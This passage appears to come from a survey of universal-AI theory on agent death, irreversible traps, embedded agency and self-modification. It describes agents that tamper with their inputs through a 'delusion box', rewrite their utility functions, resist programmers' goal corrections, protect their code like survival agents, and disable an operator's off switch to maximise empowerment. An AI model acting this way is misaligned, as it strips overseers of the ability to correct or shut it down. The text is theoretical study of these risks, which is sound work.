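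AIQI also explores more crudely than Inq. At every step, however much it has learned, it picks an action uniformly at random with a fixed probability τ. The proof requires τ to be at most ε(1 − γ)/10, where γ is the discount factor. This limit is 0.001 when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If τ is 0.001 and one of four available actions is always fatal, random exploration selects that action with probability 1 in 4,000 at each step, even when AIQI's predictions about it are perfect. A smaller τ delays death on average, but the probability of eventual death is still 1 as long as the fatal action remains available. Kim and Lee apply the same method, including the fixed rate of random actions, to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour. They suggest studying AIQI with more sophisticated exploration, which might prevent these accidental deaths. If the improved agent were asymptotically optimal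 in the full sense, the destruction theorem would also apply to it.

### The assumption that mistakes are recoverable

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids these problems by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. A common form of this assumption is ergodicity, which in this literature means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with probability 1. An agent in such a world may try everything, because it can always get back to where it was.

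Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that the assumption also comes in less obvious forms. One is returning the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, as in episodic training, and another is judging the agent only from the situation it has reached. They put asymptotic optimality in the second group because it doesn't count what happened earlier.

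They show why some such assumption seems necessary with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. If both arrangements are equally likely, an agent that has to choose ends up in Hell half the time, however clever it is. Without further help or assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

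An algorithm can depend on the assumption of ergodicity without anyone noticing until it fails. Cohen and colleagues compare this assumption with the assumption that measurement errors follow a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on the bell curve often does only slightly worse when the errors have some other shape, but one that relies on ergodicity disregards catastrophes and so is unprepared for them. Plaut and colleagues note that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Developers can confine training to a laboratory where every mistake is harmless, but a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations once it leaves.

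### Learning from a mentor

A mentor can pass on knowledge that an agent could not survive collecting for itself. Cohen and colleagues use this idea in an agent they call Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, who might be human, choose its actions. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs, as AIXI does.

The hard part of the design is deciding when to defer to the mentor. Mentee has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. It calculates how much it expects to learn by following the mentor for one step, two steps and so on, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. If its chance of deferring kept returning to some fixed level above zero, it would learn an infinite amount, so the chance must go to zero.

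Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to its mentor goes to zero, and that the value of its policy is eventually at least as high as that of the mentor's. Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among those Mentee considers, and that Mentee does not grow more far-sighted with age. Mentee may also surpass its mentor, which an agent that merely imitates could not do.

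Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells held dispensers that paid a reward of 1 three times out of four, and others held traps that gave −30 forever. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, otherwise wandering at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps. This was a favourable test, because the mentor had perfect knowledge of the only danger. A human mentor may be unable to recognise some dangers, though Cohen and colleagues expect people will often avoid complicated and unfamiliar courses of action anyway.

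Mentee's guarantee does not ensure its survival. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself on a step when it is not exploring. The guarantee would still hold, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from the history Mentee has reached, and a mentor who took over after Mentee had destroyed itself would do no better.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent tries to maximise the product of its scores over the whole run, where each score is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Repeated small risks lower a product much more than an average. A risk of 0.1 per cent at each step leaves only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

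The first result is that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. This holds even under the assumption that advice about one situation is roughly valid in similar ones. The second result is that the agent's rate of asking for help and its extra risk compared with the mentor's both go to zero as the run gets longer, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods in a world without catastrophes.

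In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and follow each along its own path, so a fall into a trap counts against the agent for the rest of the run. With no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both still go to zero. But progress can be very slow. The bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, after a million steps this allows an average shortfall of about 3 per cent when n is 1 and more than 50 per cent when n is 10.

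## What changes when the agent is part of the world that can destroy it?

The traps in these learning models can deprive an agent of all future rewards, but they never damage its reasoning. A trapped agent still works out the best action, even though no action helps. But a real agent runs on a machine, so heat, water or a person at a keyboard can alter its program and memory.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Demski and Garrabrant, contrasts traditional models, in which the agent acts on its environment from outside, with embedded agents, which are part of their environment. An embedded agent has to reason about itself as another physical system, whose parts can change and work against each other. Its model of the world also has to fit inside the world.

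### The anvil problem

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning it assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't live inside the game. In a common illustration, an anvil is about to fall on the computer running AIXI. AIXI can predict that the anvil will flatten the computer, but it cannot represent that computer as the thing making the prediction.

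The gap shows in AIXI's planning formula. With two steps to go, the value of an action is

Σ P(e₁) × max Σ P(e₂) × (r₁ + r₂)

The sums run over the possible percepts e₁ and e₂, and the maximum runs over the agent's second action. Events in the environment can change the probabilities of the percepts but cannot remove the maximum from the formula. The formula therefore treats AIXI as choosing the best possible second action, even after an accident that would have scrambled its program.

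Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step in a cool room. In a hot room it earns 0.6 whenever it picks the right one of ten actions, but the heat corrupts its program after the first step, and from then on it picks at random. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cool room is worth 5. The hot room is worth 0.6 for the first step and 0.54 for all later steps, for a total of 1.14. AIXI could know exactly how the hot room responds to every action and still value it at 6, the total for picking the right action at every step, so it would go in.

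One reply is that AIXI could learn from experience to avoid such harm. Its hypotheses include simulations of a whole physical world, containing a robot whose camera supplies the observations and whose motors carry out the actions. Such a simulation predicts that if an anvil crushes the motors, the agent's commands will have no effect and no reward will come. The same simple physics explains what happened to other machines crushed by anvils, and minor injuries to the robot would add evidence for this hypothesis. AIXI would then avoid the anvil, as it avoids other traps, because it would expect no reward after being crushed.

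The reply is convincing for damage that shows up in AIXI's percepts, as long as the early injuries aren't fatal. AIXI has more trouble learning about damage to its reasoning. Its hypotheses take actions as given and predict only percepts, so no hypothesis loses weight for failing to explain an action. Suppose an engineer repairs the overheated robot, and the robot then finds a hundred random actions in its records. It can learn what rewards followed those actions, but not that heat made it choose them.

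A hypothesis could represent the damage indirectly, as a world that responds to random commands instead of the agent's after the robot overheats. This hypothesis fits the records well if the fault is in the wiring between the program and the motors. But if the fault is in the program, the records contain the random commands themselves, and the rewards match them perfectly. The ordinary hypothesis, in which commands still work, then predicts the rewards better, so the repaired robot walks back into the hot room.

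### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent could avoid this blind spot by predicting its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts with a single mixture of programs, weighted by simplicity, as though one program might generate both. The agent's actions then count as evidence, because a program gains weight when it predicted the action the agent took.

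This can disrupt learning even in a simple environment where the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the full run of true rewards shrinks to zero, while ordinary AIXI's probability for the same rewards never falls below a fixed positive number. Renormalising the mixture fixes much of this problem. Whatever the actions, the renormalised version learns to predict any deterministic computable environment that keeps sending percepts. Whether this extends to stochastic environments is an open problem. Both proofs allow an adversary to choose the actions, and joint AIXI's own choices may never produce the harmful sequences.

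Joint AIXI would still enter the hot room, because it plans with the same maximum over its later actions. To stay out, an agent has to use its predictions about itself when it plans. Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy, optimises only its next action and relies on its self-predictions for the later ones. If it had overheated once before and recovered, it could expect to act randomly after the first step and value the hot room at about 1.14.

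Self-AIXI treats its beliefs about its policy and its beliefs about the environment as independent, so watching other robots overheat would teach it nothing about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each containing both the agent and its surroundings. A universe with two similar machines takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated machines, so an agent that favors simpler universes expects machines like itself to behave as it does. Such an agent could in principle learn from another robot's breakdown before suffering its own, but the paper applies the idea only to cooperation between agents, not to damage or death.

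An agent of this kind can be sure of learning the truth only if its hypotheses include the true universe. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI itself. Reflective oracles can answer questions about programs that consult them, which allows an agent's hypotheses to include the agent. Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting version of AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness. In their view, its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own program.

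### The simpleton gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) split the agent into code, which exists as text in the real world, and an imaginary device that can run any code instantly. At each step the device runs the current code, which outputs an action and the code for the next step. When the agent compares its options, it takes into account that the next code will make the later choices, so it doesn't assume, as AIXI does, that it will always choose well.

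An agent doesn't need to change its own code as long as nothing else can read it. If another program would do better, the agent can simulate that program and copy its actions. Once the environment can read the code, the agent may need to change it, because the environment can reward the agent for making the change.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the simpleton gambit. A scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that would make you happy forever but as intelligent as a stone, though it might go wrong. For the formal agent, the operation replaces its code with a simpleton that always takes action 0.

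Let p be the probability the agent gives to the offer being genuine. If it is genuine, the simpleton receives a reward of 1 at every step, while an agent that refuses goes on earning its usual average, r. If the offer is a trick, the worst case for accepting is that the simpleton earns nothing and an agent that refuses would have earned 1 at every step. The average reward per step is then

accepting: at least p

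refusing: at most (1 − p) + p × r

Accepting is certain to be better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that usually earns 0.5 accepts when it is more than two-thirds sure that the offer is genuine, and one that usually earns 0.9 accepts when it is more than 91 per cent sure. An agent may also accept at lower probabilities than these. For example, if refusing earned 0.5 whether or not the offer was genuine, an agent would accept once p exceeded one half.

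Agents with other goals may accept the operation too. A goal-seeking agent accepts if it has tried everything else and only the operation still seems likely to achieve its goal. A knowledge-seeking agent, which wants observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can, accepts if only simpletons can observe complicated things. The simpleton could not understand what it saw, but the agent's utility depends only on which worlds the observations rule out. It is unclear whether a prediction-seeking agent would accept, since it will learn to predict well without the operation. The survival agent refuses, because its utility drops to zero as soon as its code changes.

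Asymptotic optimality also fails to penalize an agent for taking the gambit, much as it failed with the pit. If a learning agent turns itself into a simpleton on the first step, the fully informed agent it is compared with must do the same, so the two perform identically from then on.

Orseau and Ring looked for a better standard, found problems with every candidate, and settled on an informal one that compares the agent with a rival whose code stays intact. No reward-seeking agent can meet this standard in all environments. An agent that never accepts the gambit falls short where the offer is genuine, and one that ever accepts it may be tricked and earn nothing for the rest of time, while its rival can still act.

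### Which changes an agent will make to its own goals

Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agent judges every future by its present utility function, even a future in which different code makes the choices. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Tom Everitt and three co-authors, gives this as one of two conditions for harmless self-modification, along with the agent foreseeing what the change will do.

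This example shows what happens when one of the conditions fails. A library robot gets a utility of 0.5 at each step for shelving books, and its discount factor is 0.9. It can press a button that gives it a utility of 0.1 once and replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 at every step whatever happens, so the robot would then have no reason to shelve anything.

| How the robot evaluates the button | Value of leaving it alone | Value of pressing it | Choice |
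|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to go on shelving as before | 5.0 | 5.1 | presses |
| Foresees the change, uses the new utility function | 5.0 | 10.0 | presses |
| Foresees the change, uses the present utility function | 5.0 | 0.1 | leaves it alone |

Only the third robot protects its goal. Like AIXI in the hot room, the first wrongly assumes that its later choices will stay the same. The second understands the change but presses the button because it will be satisfied afterwards.

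"Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's present goal, not to its abilities. The reward-seeker that accepts the simpleton gambit foresees what the operation will do and judges it by its present utility function, just as the third robot would. It gives up its intelligence because its goal is reward and the reward will keep coming. A robot that wants books on shelves would accept the same operation only if someone else would then shelve the books.

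The two conditions also affect how an agent responds when people want to correct its goal. If a programmer came to install a better utility function, the third robot would regard the visit much as it regards the button. The second robot would welcome the visit if the new function were easier to satisfy.

### The delusion box

The gambit requires someone to make the offer. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau instead study agents that can obtain maximal utility without outside help, because they control their own inputs. They divide the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" through which all observations must pass before reaching the agent. Each of the agent's actions includes a short program for the box to run. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything. The box stands for any shortcut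 by which an agent might tamper with its sensors or with the hardware that issues its rewards.

A reward-seeking agent programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. The agent doesn't know at first whether its world contains a box. Let P be the probability it assigns to a box existing, and r the reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Trying the box earns at least P per step on average, while not trying it earns at most P × r + (1 − P). This is the same comparison as in the simpleton gambit, and the agent uses the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r).

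A goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence that the box exists before using it. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If it could reach the goal in ten steps without the box, or use the box to fake the right observations in three, faking would yield 2⁷, or 128, times as much utility. The agent would then use the box once it assigned a probability above 1/128 to the box's existence. A prediction-seeking agent programs the box to print something predictable.

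These two agents blind themselves, because they have to replace their observations of the world. The reward-seeker can replace just the reward and leave the rest of its observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from constant use of the box, because the box prints whatever the agent has programmed it to print, which reveals little about the inner environment. The agent keeps the box open because its utility depends on what it observes from the rest of the world.

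| Agent | What gives it utility | Simpleton gambit | Delusion box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward signal | accepts | uses it |
| Goal-seeking | observations that meet the goal | accepts for some goals | uses it |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions | unclear | uses it |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out possible worlds | accepts | avoids constant use |
| Survival | unchanged code | refuses | avoids it unless the box keeps its code safe |

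### How a reward-seeker comes to act like a survival agent

Up to this point, an agent that uses the delusion box has nothing to lose, because nothing can touch its code. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the code as well as read it. Their Statement 6 says that the best reward-seeking agent now behaves exactly like the best survival agent. The argument applies to a special case with several conditions:

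- The code is always either the original or a simpleton.
- The simpleton takes the same action forever and makes the box output zero, so it receives no reward.
- The original agent can set its reward to 1 and still see everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward.
- Both agents know the environment, so neither has anything to learn.
- Both agents look equally far ahead.

Under these conditions, the original code always receives a reward of 1, since an agent that accepted a lower reward would not be the best one. The simpleton always receives 0. The survival agent's utility is also 1 while the original code is running and 0 otherwise. The reward-seeker and the survival agent therefore have the same utility at every step and choose the same actions. Because the reward-seeker's reward is already at the maximum, it only has to plan to keep its code in place.

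The result depends on what happens after the agent's code is rewritten. If the box kept running its last program after the simpleton took over, the reward would stay at 1 and the reward-seeker would have no reason to protect its code. The reward-seeker would also be indifferent to being replaced by a different but competent program that set the reward to 1. The survival agent would protect its code in both cases. If the box could raise the reward only to 0.8, the reward-seeker might risk its code for a chance of earning 1 in the inner environment, but the survival agent would never do so.

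Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. They expect the equivalence to hold more widely, for real reward-seekers that can control their inputs, and they find it reasonable to assume that learning agents would come to behave the same way. The special case establishes that an agent can act to survive even when survival is not part of its goal. The paper does not estimate how common the conditions for this are.

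The survival agent also has a weakness that is relevant to temporary shutdowns. In one environment, action 1 is safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. The agent's utility is 0 for that step, so once it gives this environment enough weight, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless and useful, even for protecting the code, the agent would not find out.

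Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a conflict once the environment can rewrite them, because they can't watch for threats in the outside world while they use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first look for a safe state in which to use the box undisturbed, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code too, because a simpleton would learn nothing, but it will accept some risk to its code if it expects to learn more. For example, suppose a simplified agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation that surprises it and has 100 steps ahead of it. At home it is perfectly safe and is surprised on one step in five, for a total utility of 20. On an expedition it would be surprised on every second step, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the environment rewrites it at the start. The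 expedition's expected utility is 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the agent goes. A survival agent would stay at home, where it can expect to remain intact for all 100 steps, compared with an average of 90 on the expedition.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that keeps interacting with the real world. But according to their companion paper, the same agent would turn itself into a simpleton if that were the only way to get new information.

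### A measure for agents that the world computes

In both 2011 papers, an external device still runs the agent's code, even if the environment has changed that code. Orseau and Ring removed this device in two stages in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. A "space-embedded" agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can change both. At each step, the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment produces the policy the agent will actually have. For a "space-time-embedded" agent, the environment also carries out the computation, so the agent gets only as much computing time as the environment provides.

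The first step is enough to rule out any reward-seeking agent that does best in every environment. For any such agent, there is an environment that detects its code, gives it a reward of 0 forever, and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

The final measure looks for the best initial program of at most l bits, where the value of a program is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [ γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ) ]

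Here π₁ is the string of bits that the programmers write into the world at the start, and πₜ is what that part of the world contains at step t. The sum runs over everything it might contain. The function ρ is a model of the universe that gives each possible content a probability based on what came before. The utility u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1. V is the expected weighted total of the utilities at every step after the start.

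The formula contains no actions, no percepts and no maximum over later choices. The agent's decisions are part of what ρ predicts, and the only choice left is the programmers' choice of π₁. If heat would scramble a program in the hot room, ρ accounts for that, and the program gets a correspondingly low score. This removes the anvil problem from the measure, although the winning program may or may not represent what an anvil could do to it.

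The limit of l bits is necessary because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. The limit corresponds to the amount of code people are willing to write. It applies only at the start, so the agent may grow afterwards.

The formula is simple but hard to use. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", which would have to be a good model of the actual universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

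### A heart among gliders

Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a large grid is either live or dead. A live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. Some patterns are stable, such as a two-by-two block of live cells. Others move, such as the glider, a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally.

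The agent starts as a square of cells, which the programmers can fill in as they like. With a limit of 10,000 bits, the square is 100 by 100. A pattern inside it is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 at every step where the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders arrive from outside, and a collision can destroy the heart.

Suppose an undefended heart has a 1 per cent chance of being hit at each step, so it lasts about 100 steps on average. If the programmers use some of their cells to build a shield that stops nine gliders out of ten, the heart lasts about 1,000 steps. With weights that shrink by 1 per cent a step, the undefended design scores 0.50 and the shielded one 0.91. A better design might detect gliders and move the heart out of their way. Orseau and Ring expect that, with enough cells, the best design may have to learn about its surroundings and respond to them intelligently.

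The heart agent doesn't need to have survival as a goal, because the utility function is part of the measure and doesn't have to appear in the agent's code. A plain wall that happened to stop every glider would score as well as an agent with a clever strategy.

Orseau and Ring mention another possible utility function that counts the live cells in the whole grid. It treats the agent's own end very differently. Two designs illustrate the difference. Guard is the shielded heart, in a grid where 1 per cent of the cells are live. Seeder has a heart that lasts ten steps and then bursts into patterns that spread across the grid, so that 3 per cent of the cells are live from then on.

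| Design | Score if utility is an intact heart | Score if utility is the share of live cells |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.91 | 0.010 |
| Seeder | 0.10 | 0.028 |

Under the second utility function, Seeder gets nearly all of its score after it stops existing. Orseau and Ring do not discuss this, but it follows from comparing their formula with the Legg–Hutter measure. That measure adds up the rewards the agent receives, and an agent that no longer exists receives nothing, so death is worth zero by default. The embedded measure adds up the utility of the world's history, which continues without the agent. Survival affects the score only if the utility function refers to it, or if the agent's presence helps bring about something else to which the function assigns utility.

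The reward scale also matters less here, because no design can shorten the history. Adding a small constant to u at every step therefore raises every design's score by the same amount, whereas in AIXI and in episodic tasks it can turn an agent that seeks its end into one that avoids it. An exception arises if ρ is a semimeasure, since some probability may then be missing and count as zero. The missing probability would represent the end of the modelled world, not just of the agent.

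A designer can also restore the reward channel by having the utility function read a particular cell in the agent's square and count 1 whenever that cell is live. Death would then once again usually lower the agent's score. But a design that made the cell part of a stable block and then fell apart around it would score perfectly, which is another form of the delusion box.

### What counts as the agent's death

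The Legg–Hutter setting defines death clearly, because percepts and actions either continue or stop. The final embedded formula has no percepts or actions. Orseau and Ring point out that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear soon after the start, and that πₜ then only marks the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. They leave open what it means for such an agent to live or die, since the answer depends on what the agent is.

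A pattern seems a better candidate for the agent's identity than its original bits or location. An agent identified with its original bits would die the first time it stored an observation, because storing anything changes the bits, and one identified with its original location would die if it stepped aside to avoid a glider. A glider has the same shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, and we naturally call it the same glider although it has moved to other cells. But somebody has to decide which pattern matters and how much it may change. In the heart example, the programmers decide this when they write the utility function.

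Copies make it harder to avoid deciding what counts as the agent's survival. Suppose a design builds a second heart some distance away, and each heart has an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction at each step. If the utility function requires the first heart to be intact, the expected lifetime is about 100 steps with or without the copy. If any intact heart will do, the expected lifetime rises to about 150 steps, and using cells for a copy can be better than using them for a shield. Losing the original heart while the copy is intact therefore counts as the agent's death only under the first utility function, although the physical events are the same.

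*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats copies in a third way. In its example, two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent cooperates because it reasons that its twin will make the same choice. Yet each still counts only its own reward, so the copy's survival would not by itself make up for the agent's death.

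An agent's memory can change while its code stays the same. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring consider environments that rewrite an agent's record of the past. An agent can detect a forgery if the record contains an action it would never have taken. But an environment can avoid detection by cutting the agent's memory short. For example, it could let the agent run for 100 steps, then erase the last 50 and alter the final remaining observation. Every action still in the record is one the agent would have chosen, so the agent can't detect the change, however often this happens.

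An agent with a reliable clock would notice the missing steps. But an environment can still deceive some reward-seeking agents any number of times with false histories of the right length, because their behaviour eventually becomes predictable. Orseau and Ring argue that a knowledge-seeking agent is too unpredictable for an environment to keep forging its history, though they note a gap in the argument.

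The survival agent of 2011 would not object to any of this, since its utility depends only on its code. By that measure, it would still be alive if its memories were replaced with a stranger's, but dead if an upgrade fixed one line of its program and preserved every memory. A utility function that depended only on its memories would give the opposite result in both cases.

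## Which measures make survival itself the test of intelligence?

Orseau and Ring devised their survival agent to compare it with agents that have other goals, not to define intelligence. Other researchers have made survival the test of intelligence, or the drive that produces intelligent behaviour. An agent that accepts shutdown may or may not count as less capable under these proposals, depending on whether they are measures of intelligence, theories of how animals behave or designs for machines.

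### The Survival Game

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called the Survival Game. Members of an imagined species enter a room one by one to answer a question. Any member that answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes if at least one member answers correctly. The fewer failures before the first success, the more intelligent the species.

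The number of failures varies from question to question, so Zhan and colleagues look at its distribution. They treat the number of attempts needed to try every possible answer as infinite, because nobody could make that many. A system is at the Limited level if the mean and variance of its failure count are both infinite, at the Capable level if only the variance is infinite, and at the Autonomous level if both are finite. If the probability of x failures falls off as 1/x^α, the mean is finite only when α is above 2, and the variance only when α is above 3.

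If α is 1.7, a system averages about 12 failures on questions it first gets wrong when there are a thousand possible answers, and about 100 when there are a million. The average keeps growing with the number of possible answers. If α is 3.5, the average stays below 2 no matter how many possible answers there are.

The AI systems give every possible answer a score, so Zhan and colleagues counted how many wrong answers scored higher than the right one, rather than making the systems guess repeatedly. For language models, the right answer was the next word in a text written by a person.

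On handwritten digits, a linear classifier was at the Limited level, a simple neural network was at the Capable level, and a network designed for images came close to the Autonomous level. Systems for harder image tasks, search, recommendation and language were nearly all at the Limited level, though language models came close to the Capable level in coding and competition mathematics. The language models were open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Later models are far more capable, so these ratings are out of date.

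Oddly, the models did worse on primary-school arithmetic than on competition problems. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to a difference between human and artificial intelligence, but the counting method may be a simpler explanation. The arithmetic answers were bare numbers, while the competition answers were worked solutions, in which many words are easy to predict from the preceding words.

Zhan and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to reach the Autonomous level. They plotted α against model size on logarithmic scales, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to α = 3. This gave about 10¹⁸ parameters for mathematics, law and coding, and 10²⁶ for general text. If hardware capacity started at a trillion parameters and doubled every 18 months, it would take 70 years to support the larger figure.

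That line extends 15 orders of magnitude beyond the largest model Zhan and colleagues fitted it to, and the larger models already fell below it on several tasks, so they call it optimistic. But they observed that newer models tend to do better, so size is not the only way to improve. They fitted α to failure counts between 10 and 100, whereas the levels depend on how often much larger counts occur. They also assumed, without checking, that the number of failures before any good answer is proportional to the number before the particular answer a person wrote. If a model ranks "big" above "large" and the writer chose "large", the method records a failure, although both words may be right.

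The Survival Game does not reward an individual for staying alive. A species can pass after 999 of its members die, as long as the thousandth succeeds. If an operator switches off an AI system between two guesses and later restarts it, its score is the same as if it had run without a break. If the operator switches it off for good before it succeeds, it has no score, because the score is defined only for systems that keep trying.

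### Empowerment

A bacterium benefits from sugar, a chimpanzee from social status and a person from money. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that all three give their owner more options. They suggest that evolution may favour a general preference for having options, which could guide an animal where it has no specific instinct. They call their measure of these options empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its later percepts:

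E(s) = max I(A; P)

Here s is the agent's situation, A is its next action or series of actions, and P is a later percept. I(A; P) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the percept reveals about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions for A. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different percepts the agent can produce (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013).

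Suppose a machine that is on can either stay on or quit, and its next percept is "on" or "off" accordingly. It can bring about two percepts, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Once it is off, no action changes its percept, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death and write that maximising empowerment gives an agent "a natural drive for death aversion".

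If an operator may also switch the machine off at each step, whatever the machine does, quitting still always leads to "off", but choosing to stay on no longer guarantees "on". The percept therefore carries less information about the action.

| Chance that the operator switches the machine off | Empowerment while on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.76 bits |
| 50% | 0.32 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

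Death leaves an agent with zero empowerment. No outcome can have less, because empowerment is measured as mutual information, which is never negative. A machine designed to maximise its empowerment would therefore have a reason to disable the operator's off switch. If the machine maximises reward instead, its designer can make death the best or the worst outcome by choosing the range of rewards.

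Empowerment still differs from survival. A machine that keeps receiving percepts but cannot influence them has zero empowerment, though it might get a perfect score on the Legg–Hutter measure. The machine in the example has 1 bit of empowerment only because it can quit. If it could only stay on, it would be perfectly safe but have 0 bits.

Empowerment, in its original form, is not a measure of intelligence either. Klyubin and colleagues calculate it for the agent's body with the controller removed, so a very capable program and a very poor one have the same empowerment in the same body. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) divides empowerment by the energy used, which comes closer to measuring capability, but it too treats empowerment as a property of the whole system, including its sensors and motors.

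An agent designed to maximise empowerment can behave usefully without being given a specific task. Salge and colleagues list balancing a pole on a cart among the successes, but they warn that such an agent will not seek out a goal that leaves it with few options. Switching itself off at the end of the day would be such a goal.

### Does AIXI maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that universal agents seek control for its own sake. This goes further than *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which derives power-seeking from the pursuit of reward.

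Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions with a weighted mixture of policies. They add a penalty for the divergence between this mixture and the optimal policy, which is zero when the two agree. The same divergence appears in a quantity called variational empowerment, which researchers use when exact empowerment is too hard to compute:

variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence

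If empowerment is 1 bit and the divergence is 0.4 bits, variational empowerment is 0.6 bits. As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises to 1 bit. Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's in the long run, and Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that AIXI also maximises empowerment.

The conclusion is stronger than the equation supports. When the divergence shrinks, the agent predicts its own behaviour better, but it doesn't necessarily gain options. In the coin game, for example, the policy with the most reward is to pull the lever that pays 2 dollars and erases the player. A Self-AIXI that knows the game predicts that it will pull the lever, so the divergence is zero, but pulling it leaves the agent with no empowerment.

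Hayashi and Takahashi also describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. An agent with a bonus for empowerment picks the region with more control. They accept that an agent motivated only by reward might be indifferent, so the example depends on the bonus. The paper contains no experiments and assumes unlimited computing power. It gives little reason to think that AIXI values its survival except as a means to reward.

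### Rewards from the body

Animals have to keep their temperature, energy and water within narrow limits. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses this need to explain where an animal's rewards come from. It defines drive as the distance between the body's current state and its ideal state, or setpoint. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to one that has already eaten too much.

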